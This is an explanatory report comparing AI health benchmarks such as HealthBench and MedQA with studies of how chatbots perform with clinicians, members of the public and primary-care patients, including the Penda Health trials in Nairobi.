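The general models scored higher than the clinical tools on both MedQA and HealthBench. Clinicians also rated the general models higher, and rated the clinical tools about the same as the AI summaries in Google Search. HealthBench scores better predicted how clearly the clinicians' ratings would separate the two groups. Claude led OpenEvidence by 14.4 points on HealthBench but by only 0.6 points on MedQA, or three questions out of 500.

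The benchmarks were less informative within the upper tier. GPT-5.2 led Claude by 11 points on HealthBench, but clinicians' ratings put both in the same tier. A hundred questions may have been too few to separate them, or the rubrics may have given credit for things that matter less to clinicians. The study can't show whether clinicians would notice a 4.2-point gap like Astra's over Sol. Its scale also differs from OpenAI's, because a panel of three language models graded the answers. The panel gave GPT-5.2 a score far above the 67.2 OpenAI reported for GPT-5.

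OpenEvidence called for a retraction. It objected that the general models could have been trained on the public benchmarks. The journal's reviewers had raised the same problem, and the researchers had added the 100 physicians' questions in response. OpenEvidence also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying the researchers had earlier sought access to its model to build a competing product. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, told Spichak that the team stood by its results and had made the required disclosures.

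The new questions do more to prevent contamination than to control for writing style. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, said general models have an advantage in such rankings because they are more fluent and conversational. Judges can still see a tool's style when its name is hidden. A later preprint ranked OpenEvidence above the general models, but OpenEvidence helped collect the data and paid the physicians who judged the answers. So even blinded comparisons can produce conflicting results about which kind of tool is better.

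All the tools in the Nature Medicine study are now dated. Since GPT-5.2, OpenAI has released GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, and OpenEvidence has launched new models.

In *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI compared physicians' replies to health conversations with those of a somewhat newer model, GPT-5.5 Instant, which it released to ChatGPT users in May 2026. The physicians had unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 replies in all, including some from older models. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant higher than both the physicians and the older models, and found fewer failures such as missed warning signs in its replies.

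GPT-5.5 Instant also did much better than GPT-5.3 Instant on OpenAI's health benchmarks, so the two measures moved in the same direction. But they may not be independent, because OpenAI turns feedback from its network of more than 260 physicians into rubrics. If the panel came from the same network, its members may share the preferences in those rubrics. The post doesn't say whether the panel came from that network or knew which replies a model had written.

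The post's most striking figure, a 71% improvement, comes from OpenAI's monitors, not the panel. The monitors look for possible factual problems in ChatGPT's health replies, and the share of replies with at least one flag fell by 71% in two months. OpenAI doesn't give the share itself, so the fall could have been from 10% to 2.9% or from 0.1% to 0.029%. If ChatGPT sent a billion health replies a week, even 0.029% would mean 290,000 flagged replies.

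A system that performs better overall can also have frequent safety problems. *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* (Diaz, 2026) reports on a Nature study in which Google's health agent beat Gemini on personal health tasks but left safety gaps in 17% of summaries. Someone who saw only the ranking would choose the agent without learning about those gaps.

### Simulated diagnosis

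In most of these comparisons, the question given to the model already contains the information needed to answer it. A doctor usually has to gather that information by asking questions and ordering tests.

Microsoft built a test of this process from 304 cases published in the New England Journal of Medicine. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* explains that the test measures diagnostic accuracy and the resources used. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, imitates a panel of physicians with different approaches to diagnosis. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reports that MAI-DxO diagnosed 85% of the cases correctly in 2025, and that Microsoft described it as four times better than experienced doctors. The Stack questioned whether success on such unusual cases would carry over to common ones.

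Microsoft's cases require the system to decide what to find out next, which HealthBench mostly doesn't. They also have a known diagnosis, so the result depends less on what a physician chose to put in a rubric. But they don't involve a patient, who might misunderstand a question, forget to mention a drug or ignore advice. The cases come from journals, which tend to publish instructive ones, so they are a poor guide to how often a system would order needless tests for people with minor complaints. MAI-DxO is a system built around a language model, so its results don't show how well Astra or any other model would do on its own.

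### Members of the public using a chatbot

A model's performance can fall sharply when an ordinary person has to describe the problem and act on the answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this in a randomised study of 1,298 UK adults, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in February 2026. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache. Participants imagined being the patient, named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose one of five actions, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance.

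The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would. Most of the control group relied on web searches or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
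| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right action | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

The control group, who used a web search or their own knowledge, chose the right action about as often as the people with chatbots. Their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher than those of the chatbot users, even though the models could nearly always name one.

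The table shows that accuracy fell at two points. The models named a relevant condition 95% of the time on average when they had the full scenario, but only 69% of the time when a participant described it. Participants then left at least half of those correct suggestions out of their final answers.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and only seven of those participants added more later. The models also made it hard to choose the right condition. Across all the conversations, they suggested an average of 2.21 conditions, of which only 34% were relevant, and participants were not much better at picking out the right ones. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly advised to seek emergency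 care.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* calls the difference between a patient's own account and a ready-written case the "preformulation gap". Doctors close this gap by taking a medical history. In an older study the paper cites, doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and history matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new outpatients. HealthBench rewards a model for asking about missing context, but each test ends with the model's reply, so it can't show whether a patient would have answered the question, understood the advice or followed it.

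Bean and colleagues also compared the participants' results with the models' scores on 236 MedQA exam questions about the same conditions and found them largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded.

They then replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real ones, and did well on different scenarios. Their choices also varied much less than people's. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did. A laboratory that tests its chatbot only on simulated patients could therefore overestimate how much it helps real ones.

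The study has important limits. Participants were imagining their symptoms, and someone in real pain might describe them more fully or think less clearly. The data dates from August to October 2024, and no one seems to have published a repeat with a current model. OpenAI says that GPT-5.5 Instant is better at asking for relevant context, which could reduce how much information users leave out. It is less clear that a more capable model would get users to follow correct suggestions, which GPT-4o's users often failed to do.

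### Urgency advice from consumer chatbots

In January 2026, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested whether ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, gave suitable advice on how urgently to seek care. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes 60 scenarios, each tested under 16 conditions that varied details such as the patient's race or whether someone played down the symptoms. Three physicians had decided the correct urgency for each scenario.

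*Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, reports that the tool recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies and too much in 65% of non-urgent cases. The tool did well on textbook emergencies such as strokes, but in one asthma case it identified early signs of respiratory failure and still advised waiting. Its alerts about a suicide crisis line appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when users described how they planned to harm themselves.

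*Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026) argues that the test itself caused many of these failures. The Mount Sinai prompts required the tool to choose A, B, C or D, even if it would normally have asked a question first. The researchers tested five general models on 17 scenarios of their own, first in this exam format and then as messages that a patient might type.

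| Model | Exam format | Patient-style messages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.4% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.1% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.5% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.8% | 72.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.5% | 71.2% |

The change of format raised accuracy by 6.4 points on average and changed the models' ranking, moving Opus 4.6 from fourth to first and Sonnet 4.6 from last to third. Forcing a choice had a larger effect on an asthma case. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter, but in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25. Both Claude models were right every time in either format.

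This is strong evidence that an exam format can make a model look more dangerous than it is, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe. The researchers couldn't test the product because it wasn't available in their region, and they used two language models, not clinicians, to classify the free-text answers. They also tried Mount Sinai's exact prompts for two emergencies, the asthma case and a case of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16 versions of each case, but Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 7 versions of the asthma case and 9 of the ketoacidosis case. Even with patient-style messages, the five models chose the wrong level of urgency about 30% of the time.

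Both studies predate Astra, and neither involved real patients. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues that did look at the care people sought. Patients were less uncertain and used healthcare more appropriately after using an AI symptom-assessment platform. Patients' use of healthcare is closer to the outcome that matters, but a platform designed to assess symptoms may work very differently from a general chatbot.

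### Care at Penda Health

The best evidence on care comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have less training than doctors. Penda's AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o to check the officers' notes during a visit. It shows a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow one for moderate concerns and a red alert for anything that could endanger the patient.

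Penda and OpenAI first studied the tool together. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without it. Physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. Ratings by GPT-4.1, HealthBench's original grader, showed reductions of 19% and 22%, which makes its estimate of the effect on treatment errors about two thirds larger than the physicians' estimate.

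Patients reported a much smaller difference. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, and the gap wasn't statistically significant.

These results also show that benchmark scores can be only loosely related to usefulness. GPT-4o scored 0.0 on HealthBench Hard in OpenAI's 2025 charts, yet clinicians made fewer errors with its help. Checking a clinician's notes is a different task from answering a difficult question alone, and Penda's prompt included a summary of relevant guidelines. The clinician could also ignore bad advice.

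Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues later ran a randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged the main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days, which occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group.

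The raw odds of failure were 1.08 times as high with the tool as without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, they were 0.77 times as high, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The direction probably changed because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. For example, one clinic accounted for 23% of the AI group's patients but 9% of the control group's. If treatment failed more often at that clinic, the imbalance would have made the tool look worse in the raw figures. The adjusted estimate is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

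The tool did improve the notes. Experts were more likely to consider the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate in the AI group, with odds about 1.7 times as high for each. Better decisions may have made little difference to short-term outcomes because treatment rarely failed in either group. Clinicians also didn't always act on the advice. Experts rated 92% of 1,000 red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians had followed only 19.5% in full.

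Some benefits may also take longer than 14 days to appear. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed Njeri, a clinical officer who said AI Consult helped her notice a sign of a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the defect and started treatment. One such case could change a child's life while barely affecting the trial's main result, though a single story can't show how often this happens.

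The trial used a May 2025 version of GPT-4o, and there seems to be no trial of similar size that measures patient outcomes with a newer model. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) covers a smaller study at one hospital, where physicians watched every conversation. No conversation met the study's safety criteria for stopping, but the physicians had to correct or supplement up to six. With only 98 conversations, the true rate of ones that meet the stopping criteria could still be as high as about 3%. The study, which Google's parent company funded, had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the chatbot improved care.

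### Measuring the same models both ways

GPT-4o has a HealthBench score, a result with the public and a result in clinics, but one model can't show whether a higher score leads to better outcomes. For that, researchers would have to measure several successive models in the same ways and compare the changes:

slope = change in outcome ÷ change in benchmark score

Suppose a study like the one at Oxford found that 2 percentage points more people chose the right action with Astra than with Sol, and 4 points more with Sol than with GPT-5.5. The corresponding length-adjusted gains on HealthBench Professional were 4.2 and 8.7 points, so in both comparisons the share of people choosing correctly would have risen by about half a percentage point per benchmark point. That would be a reason to expect better decisions from a further benchmark gain. If the ratio varied widely or changed sign from one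 release to the next, benchmark gains would be a poor guide to people's decisions. Two comparisons would be too few to show whether the ratio is consistent, but laboratories release new models often enough to add more.

A study with the public would be cheap for a laboratory. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or less than £3,000 in total. They collected 600 responses per model, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 8 points between two models in how often people chose the right action. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 1,560 responses per model, so paying participants to compare Astra with Sol would cost about £3,500 if each person answered two scenarios. A laboratory could still afford to detect a 2-point difference, which would take more than six times as many people.

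The models would need the same settings in both tests. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, because advice is much less useful once a clinician has made a decision. OpenAI's launch post gives Astra's highest score across all effort levels. If that score came from a setting too slow for a clinic, it wouldn't predict how the model would perform there.

The product around the model would also have to stay the same, because a trial that changed both couldn't show which one had helped. Clinicians had to open an early version of AI Consult themselves, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda then redesigned it to run automatically.

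AI Consult can run on other models, so Penda could randomly assign clinicians to an older or a newer one. Physicians could then compare the number of errors in the two groups' notes, as they did in the first study. Differences in hospital admissions and deaths would be much harder to detect because these events are rare. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that finding a modest effect on them could require more than 100,000 patients, and an AI laboratory might well replace both models before such a trial ended.
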